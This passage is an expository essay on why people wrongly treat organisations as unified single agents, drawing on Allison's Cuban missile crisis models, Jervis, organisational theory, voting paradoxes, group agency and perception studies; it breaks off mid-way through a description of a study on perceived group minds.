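# Why organisations look like single agents from outside, and why the mistake survives its correction

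## What it means to treat an organisation as one agent

An organisation is a group of people who divide up work under a common arrangement, such as a company, a ministry, a university or an army. In ordinary speech, people talk about organisations as if they were persons, saying that a company wants a larger share of the market or that a government fears its neighbour. Political scientists use the term *unitary actor* for an organisation or state modelled as one decision-maker with consistent beliefs and preferences. People who use this model attribute a *unified purpose* to the organisation, meaning one set of goals that the organisation as a whole holds and that explains what it does. This is sometimes correct, because some organisations are group agents, whose members have organised themselves so that the group forms and acts on its own judgements and goals. *Over-attribution of unity*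 is the mistake of attributing more shared purpose, planning or central control to an organisation than it has.

An invented case shows the mistake. On Monday a bank notifies its customers that the monthly charge for an overdraft will rise from £6 to £8. On Thursday it sends them a letter apologising that its fees have been hard to follow. One customer compares the two letters and concludes that the bank timed the apology to soften the increase. A woman who works there knows that the letters came from different teams and that neither team had read the other's. The pricing team settled the new charge in the spring and chose to introduce it at the start of the accounting year. The complaints team wrote the apology after a bad quarter of correspondence and posted it as soon as the lawyers had approved the wording.

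The customer could still have been right. A chief executive might have ordered both letters for the reason the customer suspects, and the envelopes would have looked the same. The customer has noticed only one of the two explanations that fit the evidence.

### Four claims inside "the bank wants"

If asked to explain the letters, the customer would probably say that the bank wants to squeeze people and keep them quiet. That explanation contains four claims: that the bank has one goal, that it has one body of knowledge, so whatever any part knows, the whole knows, that somebody directs every part from one point of control, and that there is a plan behind each visible act. People tend to accept all four together, but any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

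Suppose that a managing director approves every letter, that all the staff read the same files, and that nothing goes out by accident. The head of lending wants fee income, and the head of branches wants to keep customers. The director needs both of them, so she approves the letter announcing the increase for one and the letter of apology for the other. Knowledge, control and planning are all in place, but the two letters result from a bargain rather than a single goal.

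Now suppose everyone at the bank shares the goal of keeping customers, and the director again approves both letters after proper planning. The complaints team has learned that customers resent the overdraft charge more than any other, but has not told her. Because the bank lacks a single body of knowledge, she raises the one fee she would have left alone had she known.

A federation of local savings banks under one brand can lack a single point of control. Its managers share an aim, use the same records and plan carefully, but each local board sets its own charges and no office can overrule it. The northern board might raise its fee in the same week that the southern board apologises for its own fee, and customers who know only the brand would see one bank contradicting itself.

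A small bank may send out a letter that nobody planned, even if it has a single owner who has one aim, knows everything her staff know and can stop anything she likes. For example, a programmer may have tied one of the bank's charges to the rate of inflation years ago and then left. Even if nobody has looked at the formula since, it can still produce a new charge and a letter announcing it.

The same claims appear in more formal terms throughout the study of foreign policy. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) sets out what analysts assume when they treat a nation as a unitary actor. They assume that the nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives, and a single estimate of the consequences of each. They also treat the sum of what a government's representatives do about a problem as the nation's chosen solution. This assumption leaves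 no room for unplanned acts, because whatever anyone in the government did counts as part of the choice.

### When shorthand becomes a mistake

It is still reasonable to say that a bank raised its fees. Allison himself called the treatment of nations as rational individuals "a productive shorthand", which turns an unmanageable mass of activity into something a person can think about. The shorthand becomes a mistake when a prediction or a judgement of blame depends on a unity the organisation doesn't have.

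"My bank charges £8 for an overdraft" passes that test easily. So does a demand that the bank refund a wrongly taken fee, since the demand rests on a contract and doesn't depend on what the staff have in common. A customer who expects the bank to cancel the increase because it has apologised is less justified, because her prediction assumes that the same goal produced both letters. A customer who calls the apology a lie is blaming the people who wrote it as if they had known about the increase, when only the pricing team knew.

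American lawyers have long had to manage this difference, because judges must often ask what Congress meant by a statute. Manning (2015) observed in *Inside Congress's Mind* that schools of thought as different as legal realism and modern pragmatism share the premise that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on the difficult questions that end up in court. The schools have argued mainly about method and about which way of reading statutes best respects the supremacy of the legislature. On that premise, a judge may still write "Congress intended", as long as the ruling does not depend on several hundred legislators having had the same thought.

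A real case from foreign policy resembles the bank's two letters. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was deploying a system to shoot down incoming missiles while it also seemed to be pursuing détente, an easing of tension with the West. *The New York Times* asked what objective could explain such heavy spending at that time, and the American President called the combination a paradox. Allison replied that the question arises only for people who already assume that one consistent actor chose both courses. He was explaining the observers' puzzlement, and did not show in that passage that separate Soviet offices were behind the two courses. A perfectly united government might want both missile defences and better relations.

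Allison compared the analyst to someone who follows a game of chess on a screen that shows the moves but hides whoever makes them. The watcher would naturally assume that a single player is making the moves in order to win. After several games, a careful watcher might begin to doubt this. The king's rook, bishop and pawns keep repeating the same attack, as if somebody were following a fixed routine. A black rook's move helps to lose a black knight and gains Black nothing in return, but leaves the rook as the main guard on its side of the board. A watcher who insists on a single player has to invent a deep strategy to explain such moves or conclude that the player is foolish.

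### Jervis's Hypothesis 9

A few months before Allison's paper, another political scientist, Robert Jervis, described the error in general terms. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) contains fourteen hypotheses about how the leaders of states misread one another. Hypothesis 9 is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is".

Jervis described two related habits. Observers squeeze too many complex events into one pattern, and are reluctant to admit that a particular incident falls outside their theory of the other side. He noted that Soviet leaders consciously held an extreme version of this view and seemed to believe that nothing is accidental. Observers also overestimate how united the other side is and how far it follows a coherent policy. They give too little weight to internal bargaining, internal misunderstandings,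 and subordinates who do not follow instructions, all of which are ordinary sources of policy. Saying "the bank wants" implies that the bank has a single goal, a single body of knowledge, and a single point of control. Bargaining undermines the first assumption, misunderstanding the second, and disobedience the third. Squeezing events into one pattern also leads observers to see a plan behind acts that were not planned.

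Jervis's explanation is that outsiders seldom know in detail how another state makes policy. They see only what he called "the finished product", and they find it simpler to construct a rational explanation for it. His next hypothesis describes a related mistake, in which a government hears mostly from another country's foreign office and takes that office's position for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Jervis attributed this partly to their ambassadors having talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the Japanese minority that favoured such action.

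Jervis ends his explanation of Hypothesis 9 by remarking that people reason in this way even though they know that such an analysis could not explain their own policies. Ignorance of how governments work therefore cannot be the only cause of the mistake. A minister who has sat through months of compromise in her own government knows that policy need not follow a single plan, yet she still sees one behind a rival government's actions.

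Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy under President Nixon, described the same thing from the inside. In a passage from *White House Years* (1979), reproduced in the quotation collection WIST (2009), he compared the two superpowers to heavily armed blind men in a room, each sure that the other can see. He wrote that each side credits the other with a "consistency, foresight and coherence that its own experience belies". The Christian Science Monitor's review of the memoirs, *Kissinger revisited*, quotes a warning he sent to Nixon in 1969. He told Nixon that much of Soviet policy from the Cuban missile crisis to the invasion of Czechoslovakia had been improvised, although it is always tempting to arrange Soviet moves into a grand design.

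The Soviets read him in a similar way. In a record of a conversation that the National Security Archive has published, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger he was impressed by how precisely the administration had moved, one step at a time, and said he had reported this to Moscow. Kissinger encouraged the impression by replying that the American moves on Vietnam were fully worked out for the next few months, and perhaps they were. The anecdote shows what Dobrynin believed, or found it polite to say, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong.

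Jervis saw the same tendency in groups other than states. In a footnote to Hypothesis 9, he cited a book on conflict in industry by Robert Blake, Herbert Shepard and Jane Mouton. In labour disputes, he reported from it, managers may wrongly believe that the union takes its orders from the international union's head office, while the union may wrongly believe that the managers take theirs from the company's central headquarters. He added in the same footnote that Democratic and Republican members of the US House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united, so at least one group must be mistaken.

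The finding about the House comes from *The Congressman* (Clapp, 1963), which drew on recorded discussions at a Brookings Institution round table in 1959 and some further interviews. In it, politicians describe their own working lives, and their testimony does not obviously apply to the people who vote for them. When YouGov asked Americans about the parties, 50% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans described the Democrats as more united than usual, and Republicans were also the most likely to call their own party united. The question involved a comparison with the past, and loyal voters may simply mean "united" as a compliment. Still, these answers show the opposite pattern to Clapp's. The results may differ because members of Congress sit through their own party's quarrels, which most voters never see.

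Jervis called his article a research note, and he ran no experiment for it. He argued from diplomatic history and from other people's psychology, such as Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman's finding that people are slower to recognise a playing card whose suit and colour do not match. He also warned that states are not individuals and that applying psychology to organisations requires great care. In the same article he wrote of how "the state feels it will act", but this shorthand is harmless because his argument does not depend on states having feelings. His cases show that leaders have made the mistake but not how common it is, because he did not count the occasions on which leaders judged the other side's unity correctly or underestimated it.

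Jervis also thought that a wrong reading can be reasonable. An observer with one eye open cannot tell a nearby golf ball from a more distant basketball if both cast the same image on the retina. Jervis thought such cases were rare in vision but frequent in international relations, where the evidence almost always permits several interpretations. The bank's customer, who has two letters and no view of the building, is in much the same position.

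Insiders can be wrong too. *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow's later book on the missile crisis, opens with a remark by Alexis de Tocqueville that people who live among disconnected daily facts attribute everything to particular incidents, while others always look for general causes. He presumed that both are equally deceived. The bank employee who sees two departments may be missing a director who pressured both. Insiders can also overestimate the unity of their own side. Jervis recounts that during a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, agents on the spot behaved provocatively. The governments in Washington and Berlin were in effect outsiders to their own people there, and each assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

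Hypothesis 9 has since become part of general advice on decision-making. A list of biases made available by the Nautilus Institute (2012) includes a "Presumption of Unitary Action by Organizations", with a warning to decision-makers that others will make the same mistake about them. The warning helps only if people can act on it, and Jervis's remark about people's own policies gives some reason to doubt that they can.

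His account raises three questions. The first is where the impression of unity comes from, and how much of it the observer's mind supplies when the evidence is thin. The second is why a person who knows the muddle in one organisation does not expect it in the next. The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar lapse in newspaper readers and called it Gell-Mann amnesia. The third, and the hardest to answer, is why people keep making the mistake after they become aware of it, even when, like Kissinger's blind men, they have their own experience to correct them.

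## How organisations act, and when they act as one

To judge whether someone has overestimated an organisation's unity, we have to know how it came to act as it did. Allison tried to work this out for one decision, President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, after the American government discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. He explained the blockade three times, each time with a different model of government.

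### One blockade, three explanations

The rational actor model treats a government as a single actor that chooses the best of its options. Kennedy's advisers, who met as the Executive Committee or ExComm, considered six: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites alone, and a blockade. Doing nothing would have made American warnings look empty. An invasion would have sent American troops against 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have provoked an attack on Berlin or Turkey. A blockade was forceful but left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any fighting would start at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger. To explain the blockade, an analyst using this model needs only to show that it was the best choice.

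In Allison's organisational process model, leaders can choose only among things their organisations already know how to do. Kennedy made a real choice when he ordered the blockade of Cuba, but a label in American manuals had removed the limited air strike that he and most of ExComm at first wanted. They had left the details of the strike to the Air Force, whose planners began with an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. The planners added airports, storage depots and, out of deference to the Navy, the guns facing the American base at Guantanamo. The manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so the planners also assumed they would have to bomb a wide area. The advisers could not understand why the operation had grown so large. On the Sunday before he announced the blockade, Kennedy asked once more about a small strike, and the general in charge of tactical air forces told him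 that it would be at most 90% effective. A week later, closer study showed that the missiles could be moved, but that moving one took six days. The planners then put the small strike back on the list, but the blockade was already under way.

The bureaucratic politics model is about the leaders themselves, who have different jobs and want different things. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Kennedy could not ignore the missiles, because he had publicly staked his authority on there being none and congressional elections were a few weeks away. Once McNamara realised the President would insist on a strong response, he fell back on the blockade. The President's brother, Robert Kennedy, and speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, joined him. The President trusted these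 three more than he trusted the advocates of bombing, and they could cite the Air Force's mistaken estimate. Allison thought the air strike might have gone ahead if any one of these factors had been missing.

These explanations can all be partly true. A president may choose sensibly from options that other people's routines have narrowed, after his friends have won an argument. Allison wanted the two newer models to supplement the rational actor model, and he described his three accounts as exercises in forming hypotheses, not testing them.

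Allison also had to rely on the public record and on interviews with people who had taken part. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes the early writing on the crisis as a portrait of a heroic president and his brother who made the Soviets back down. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that since 1997 scholars have had recordings that Kennedy secretly made of the ExComm meetings. Robert Kennedy had claimed that in the first five days the advisers spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. According to History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, the tapes prove this false, and morality was not even a main theme. Allison had written that Robert Kennedy's moral objections played an important part in turning the President against the air strike, so this correction weakens his account of the bargaining more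 than his account of the Air Force. It also shows that replacing an outsider's simple picture with an insider's memoir can introduce new errors.

Another correction concerns 24 October, when Soviet ships seemed to stop just short of the blockade. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, remarked that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had blinked, and Allison repeated the story. Research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, published by the National Security Archive (2008), found that the ships carrying missiles were by then heading home and at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. The columnist Alex Beam, in *Facts are a Casualty of Missile Crisis*, adds that two of the ships had turned round the day before, and counts the mistake about one of them, the *Kimovsk*, among several in Allison's book. Rusk had mistaken an earlier Soviet decision for a reaction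 to what the Americans were doing at that moment.

Allison's account is stronger on the position of the blockade. Published accounts said that Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think, and that the Navy complied despite the admirals' protests. Allison compared when and where sailors boarded a freighter with how long they had followed it, and concluded that their destroyer must have started from the original line, 500 miles out. Colman (2018) gives the same distance for the original zone, and the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* reports that Soviet merchant ships were still stopping at a 500-mile line on 31 October. This evidence fits Allison's conclusion, but it doesn't establish whether the Navy resisted a clear order or Kennedy never insisted on one.

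Political scientists have also objected to the models themselves. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the 1999 revised edition still failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unsolved. Allison's case remains good evidence that routine and bargaining can shape a decision that looks from outside like a single choice, but it cannot show how often they do, because he chose one crisis whose outcome he already knew.

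### Firms that pursue one goal at a time

Allison's account of routines drew on *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March, who held that "people (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things and stay together by bargaining. The bargains produce limits, such as a minimum profit, a steady rate of production and an acceptable level of sales, but rarely a goal that everyone shares.

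These limits often conflict, and Cyert and March argued that firms cope by attending to them one at a time. Suppose a furniture maker's shops complain of late deliveries in the spring, so the factory builds up its stock. In the autumn the finance director finds too much money tied up in that stock and orders a clearance sale. Nobody at the firm had to decide whether prompt delivery matters more than cash. A competitor who sees the build-up and then the sale may well conclude that the firm had been preparing a price war for six months.

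Cyert and March also showed how much of a firm's behaviour a routine can explain. In one department of a large store, the buyer priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. By applying the store's pricing rules to a sample of new goods, they predicted about 95% of the prices to the penny, without a theory of what the store wanted. Someone must once have chosen the rule for a reason, so a routine can preserve an old purpose long after the person who chose it has left. Insiders may not notice this either. Ruthanne Huising found that employees who mapped their own companies' work learned that nobody had designed the whole.

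March went further with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They described organisations such as universities, where people have unclear preferences, don't fully understand how their own organisation works, and drift in and out of meetings. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive more or less independently. A meeting about a new building becomes the "garbage can" into which one professor throws her complaint about teaching loads and another throws the computer system he has been promoting for years. The decision depends heavily on who was in the room and what else was happening that week. In their computer simulation, organisations often made decisions without solving the problems attached to them, either because a choice went through before the problems arrived or because the problems had moved to another meeting.

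The simulation shows that such a process can produce decisions, but not that universities work this way. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) that the computer program does not even represent the verbal theory well. The theory still describes an extreme that the other accounts leave out. Kennedy's advisers at least agreed on what they were deciding, and the furniture maker's managers each knew what they wanted.

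### From members' preferences to the organisation's

Clear preferences and a fair vote do not guarantee that an organisation has a consistent aim. Suppose three hospital directors must decide whether to build a new wing, lease space nearby or wait. Adams ranks the options build, lease, wait. Brown ranks them lease, wait, build. Clark ranks them wait, build, lease.

If the directors vote between building and leasing, Adams and Clark carry the vote for building. Adams and Brown carry leasing against waiting, and Brown and Clark carry waiting against building. Each vote passes by two to one. Together the votes rank building above leasing, leasing above waiting, and waiting above building, so the board has no consistent ranking even though each director does. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed such votes in 1785.

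The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts building against leasing first, building wins and then loses to waiting. If she starts with leasing against waiting, leasing wins and then loses to building. If she starts with waiting against building, waiting wins and then loses to leasing. The minutes will show a clear majority each time. A local reporter who reads that the board voted to wait may write that the hospital is cautious, though a different order would have made it look bold.

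A cycle arises only when the directors disagree in a particular way. If each director picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. If all three saw leasing as the middle course between building and waiting, none would rank it last, and no cycle could arise. Clark would then rank the options wait, lease, build, and leasing would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

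Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking if it must also respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to a third, and avoid simply following one person. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* argues by analogy that when separate departments form an organisation's beliefs, make its policies and carry them out, no design can guarantee that the results will fit together. This is plausible, but Arrow's proof covers only rankings, so the broader claim needs evidence from organisations.

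Arrow's theorem also leaves open what a board with an imperfect rule will do. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, derive an organisation's preferences from its members' preferences and their decision rule. They start with each member's utility, a number for how much the member likes a project with outcome *x*. Because people judge imperfectly, a member with utility *u* approves the project with probability *s* = 1/(1 + e^−*u*), which is one half when *u* is zero. They then combine the members' probabilities according to the decision rule. Finally, they calculate the utility a single person would need to approve projects with the same probability as the organisation. This is *u* = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is now the organisation's probability of approval.

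Suppose an organisation has two members who are undecided about a project, so each has a 50% chance of approving it. If both must approve, the organisation has a 25% chance of approving the project, like a single person whose utility for it is about −1.1. If either member can approve alone, a rule known as polyarchy, the chance is 75% and the equivalent utility is about +1.1. The rule therefore makes the organisation lean against the project or towards it, even though neither member leans either way.

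Csaszar and Eklund find that the utility of a two-member group under unanimity stays close to the lowest of three numbers: one member's utility, the other's, and the sum of the two. Under polyarchy, it stays close to the highest. Earlier marketing research had assumed that a group's utility is an average of its members' utilities, but the sum can make the group more extreme than either member. When both dislike a project, a group that needs unanimity is even less likely to approve it than either would be alone.

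An organisation's attitude to risk can differ from that of every member. In one example, members A and B face a bet that pays either 10 or −10. For a payoff of *x*, A's utility is 5 + *x* and B's is −5 + 3*x*. On their own, A would accept the bet with at least a 25% chance of winning and B with at least about 58%. The organisation needs at least 73% under unanimity but only 11% under polyarchy.

The calculation in this example treats the organisation as one mind that applies the derived utilities to a win and a loss and then weighs them. If A and B each weighed the bet for themselves and then voted, both would favour it at any chance of winning above 58%, and the unanimity rule would hardly ever block it. The derived utilities correctly summarise how the organisation responds to projects with a given outcome, but applying them to gambles assumes some of the unity that the method was supposed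 to derive.

Csaszar and Eklund also consider members who want opposite things. In their example, half of an academic department prefers to hire theoreticians and the other half empiricists. If hiring requires unanimity, the department behaves as if it preferred candidates in the middle, though no member does. It approves even the most acceptable candidate only about 20% of the time. A rejected applicant might reasonably infer that the department values balance, and she could predict its next appointment quite well from that belief, even though it is false of every member.

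This result partly supports treating an organisation as a unitary actor. A coalition can behave regularly enough for an outsider to model it as one decision-maker, if the outsider gets its decision rule right. So far, though, the evidence is mathematical. Csaszar and Eklund use simple rules and fixed preferences, and leave future experiments to test whether real groups behave as the formulas predict.

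### Groups with judgements of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make the stronger claim that some groups really are agents, and that this follows from the very disagreements that seem to be evidence against it. Their argument begins with a problem that legal scholars found in courts with several judges.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. All three accept this and vote as follows.

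| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Hill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Moss | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Reed | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges reasons correctly, but different majorities find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. A court that must give reasons can't issue a judgement combining these findings, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The court could count only the votes on liability and find for the defendant, but no majority would support any reason for that result. Or it could vote separately on the contract and the breach and let the law determine liability from those votes, in which case it would hold him liable although two of the three judges think he isn't.

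List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond this court. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions if it must accept any consistent set of individual views and treat all members and all questions alike. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This pressure grows over time, because earlier decisions constrain later ones. In an example of Pettit's, a political party promises not to raise taxes and later promises to spend more on defence. When it decides the rest of the budget, it can't simply follow the current majority view, because its promises already rule out many of the options.

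List and Pettit define an agent as anything that represents the world, has goals, and can act on both. A group that keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them meets this definition. They do not claim that such a group is conscious or that it exists apart from its members. The court's judgements depend entirely on what its judges think and do. But two courts whose judges give the same answers on whether the defendant is liable can reach different verdicts. The court's judgement is its own in the sense that it cannot be worked out from those answers alone.

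A sceptic can reply that three people agreed to follow a procedure and then followed it, and that nothing else needs explaining. List and Pettit accept that people carry out everything the court does. But they argue that explaining a long series of consistent judgements person by person is usually impractical and would miss a pattern that anyone dealing with the court needs to know about.

Manipulation is harder to dismiss. Judge Moss thinks the defendant isn't liable. If he sees that the court will vote question by question, he can pretend to doubt that there was a valid contract, which changes the majority on that question and therefore the verdict. The court's judgement is still consistent, but it results from one member's tactics. The discursive dilemma also shows only that group agents are possible. Courts have to follow precedent and publish their reasons, and many committees don't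 have to do either. If the hospital board took its votes in an arbitrary order, it could go round its cycle for years without anyone noticing an inconsistency to repair.

If List and Pettit are right, disagreement among members is poor evidence that an organisation does not act as one. A lawyer who has read only the court's judgements can predict its next ruling quite accurately, though a clerk who hears the three judges argue every afternoon may conclude that the court has no view of its own.

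### When the unitary actor predicts well

The lawyer's success suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed it for minds in general in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). A person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he holds that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts over a wide range of cases really does have beliefs and desires. Applied to Allison's hidden chess game, the test is whether assuming a single player keeps predicting the next move, however many people are moving the pieces.

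Predicting a move is much harder than explaining it afterwards, because an ingenious analyst can find a goal to fit almost any action. Allison noticed that when a prediction from the rational actor model failed, analysts often blamed a mistake by the other side. In the late 1950s, for instance, Americans expected the Soviet Union to build large numbers of intercontinental missiles quickly. When it didn't, they concluded that it had missed its opportunity. Allison suggested instead that the Soviet army's ground forces, which controlled the missiles until 1960, had little interest in fighting on another continent. He too was explaining the outcome afterwards, so the case is clearer evidence against the unitary prediction than for his explanation.

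Defenders of the unitary-actor model can point out that it needs little information. In Allison's statement of the model, a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the disadvantages of that option grow. That may hold even for a badly divided government, as long as the disadvantages affect most of the people who have a say. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximised profits, partly because those that stray too far from doing so tend to go out of business. Anyone can predict that petrol stations will charge more when the wholesale price goes up, without knowing anything about their managers. When every part of an organisation faces the same strong pressure, a model that ignores the parts loses very little accuracy.

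The same model does worse on questions of detail. Khrushchev might have inferred from a general rule about costs that Kennedy would not accept the missiles, but he could not have inferred from it how far from Cuba Soviet ships would meet the first American destroyer.

### Signs that an organisation is acting as one

Organisations vary widely in how much they act as one. The mechanisms described above imply five signs to look for, though these are not a measured scale.

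An organisation with few veto points (people or offices whose refusal can stop a decision) can change course without bargaining at every stage. A founder who holds most of the votes can reverse a policy in an afternoon, while a federation of local savings banks may need the consent of every board. The number of people who can act without permission also matters. Under Csaszar and Eklund's polyarchy, nobody has a veto, yet each member can commit the organisation to something the others oppose.

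Outsiders can observe an organisation's spending fairly easily. Allison described government departments as concerned above all with their staff and funding, and noted that budgets usually start from last year's figures and change a little at a time. If one authority controls the whole budget, a new priority should soon move money from one department to another. If a chief executive announces a new strategy and every division still has the same share of spending two years later, the strategy has probably had little effect on what the organisation does.

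Sharing information lets separate offices act on one plan. An outsider can sometimes check whether two offices share information by asking one about something only the other has been told. If, within a day or two, the first office's answer matches what the other was told, the two are at least in contact. Having a common database doesn't prove that anyone reads it.

Leaders also need to be able to remove subordinates who ignore them. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which looked the same afterwards. During the blockade, McNamara went to Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, and demanded to know how his ships would make the first interception. Anderson waved a manual of Navy regulations at him, shouted that it was all in there, and suggested that he go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Anderson's term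 ended in 1963, and Kennedy did not reappoint him. The President therefore had some power over him, but it worked too slowly to control where a destroyer was on a given night of the blockade.

The most informative sign that a group is pursuing a goal is that it looks for another route when somebody blocks the first. Suppose a regulator bans the overdraft charge at the bank with the two letters. If the management is determined to collect a certain income from fees, a new charge will probably appear elsewhere within months. If the old charge came from a formula that everyone had forgotten, nothing will replace it. People who follow a routine tend to repeat the same act even where it defeats the purpose. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise a deployment that was supposed to be secret.

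The Soviet example also shows why unity is seldom all or nothing. Khrushchev and his colleagues deliberately decided to send the missiles, but the crews who built the missile sites were following habit. Whether the Soviet Union was acting as one therefore depends on whether the question is about the decision or the construction.

### Missing a real plan

A person who has learned to look for routines and rival departments can make the opposite mistake and miss a real purpose. *Mistakes by organizations (2023)* discusses the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The essay attributes the design to loose connections between units that were each acting sensibly, and holds that the top executive never intended to sell a dangerous car. A commenter objected that an executive who cuts safety work to improve short-term figures, and who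 gains from those figures, has revealed a preference even if he would rather nobody got hurt. The commenter offered no evidence about what Ford's executives knew, and neither explanation can be settled without it. But the objection is sound in general, because a leader can deliberately create conditions that make harm likely and leave the details to a disorganised staff, and an outsider who sees only the disorganisation will excuse him.

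In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev persuaded the ruling Soviet committee to approve putting missiles in Cuba. On 19 September, weeks before the blockade, the board that spoke for all the American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles there. Americans already had several pieces of evidence to the contrary, but no one person had seen them all. Shipping experts had noticed two Soviet timber ships with very large hatches riding high in the water, as if they carried something bulky but light. A refugee reported that Castro's pilot had boasted, after a night's drinking, of having atomic weapons. An agent had seen the rear end of a large missile on 12 September, but his reports took nine to twelve days to reach Washington.

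John McCone, the director of the CIA, had told Kennedy in August that the only explanation he could see for the material going into Cuba was that the Russians were preparing to bring in offensive missiles. He had read separate shipments as steps in a single plan, and he was right. Kennedy took this for the suspicion of a hawk, and McCone may have been inclined to suspect the worst whatever the ships were carrying. McCone then left for a honeymoon on the French Riviera and sent back a stream of telegrams, which his deputy was reluctant to pass on outside the CIA. Allison considered the September estimate reasonable given the information its writers had. Even after officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilot should fly it. The plane photographed the missiles on 14 October.

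## How people come to see a group as having a mind

Neither John McCone nor the bank's customer could watch a decision being made, whether by Soviet leaders to send missiles to Cuba or by anyone at the bank to send two letters. Each had only a few separate acts to go on and concluded that somebody had meant them to go together. Psychologists have studied how people reach such conclusions by asking them about clubs, companies, cartoon shapes and films of fish. Their experiments suggest that certain cues first make a collection of individuals look like one thing. Observers then credit that thing with plans and intentions, and tend to see less of a separate mind in each individual.

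### How a collection comes to look like one thing

In 1958 the American psychologist Donald Campbell asked whether a social group is as real as a stone or a teacup. He coined the word *entitativity* for being a real, single thing, though psychologists now mostly use it for the degree to which people perceive a collection as one coherent thing. Campbell took his tests for entitativity from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people visually sort a scene into objects. The parts of a stone, for example, lie close together (proximity), look alike (similarity) and move together (common fate). His fourth test was *pregnance*, which means that the parts form a good or complete figure.

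The same tests work on people. Passengers waiting for different buses stand close together, but a late bus affects only some of them and they soon scatter. Players in a football team dress alike, move up the field together, and win or lose together.

Campbell was defending the view that groups are real, so he treated the cues as evidence that they are. The cues are weaker evidence that a group has a single purpose. For example, if the central bank raises interest rates, every high-street bank may raise its overdraft charge in the same month. The banks resemble one another and act at the same time without any agreement between them.

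Movement alone can create an impression of purpose. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers described it as a story about characters who chased and fought one another. Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated the experiment in 1999 with groups of shapes as well as single ones. When the groups moved in the way most likely to suggest a purpose, viewers described them as purposeful as often as they did single shapes.

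Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl showed viewers a screen of darts that moved at random but always pointed towards one disc. Viewers felt that the darts were hunting the disc as a pack, and when they steered the disc themselves, they kept it away from the darts. The false pack also made it harder for them to spot a shape that really was chasing the disc. The darts all pointed at the same thing, but none of them was following anything. A firm might feel hunted for much the same reason if six departments of a ministry write to it in one week because a new law has just taken effect.

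Grouping can also make individuals harder to see. Bai and Scholl describe earlier experiments in which people had to estimate quickly how many discs were on a screen. Participants gave lower estimates when thin lines joined the discs in pairs.

### What happens to the members

In four studies published in 2012, Adam Waytz and Liane Young examined how a group's cohesion affects whether people see it as having a mind. In the first, 24 people recruited online rated 20 groups, including blondes, Facebook users, the New York Yankees, McDonald's and the US Marine Corps. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much each group had a mind of its own, meaning that it could make plans, have intentions and think for itself. They rated the group's average member in the same way. Finally, they rated the group's cohesion, meaning how similar and closely knit its members were and how much they shared a common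 fate.

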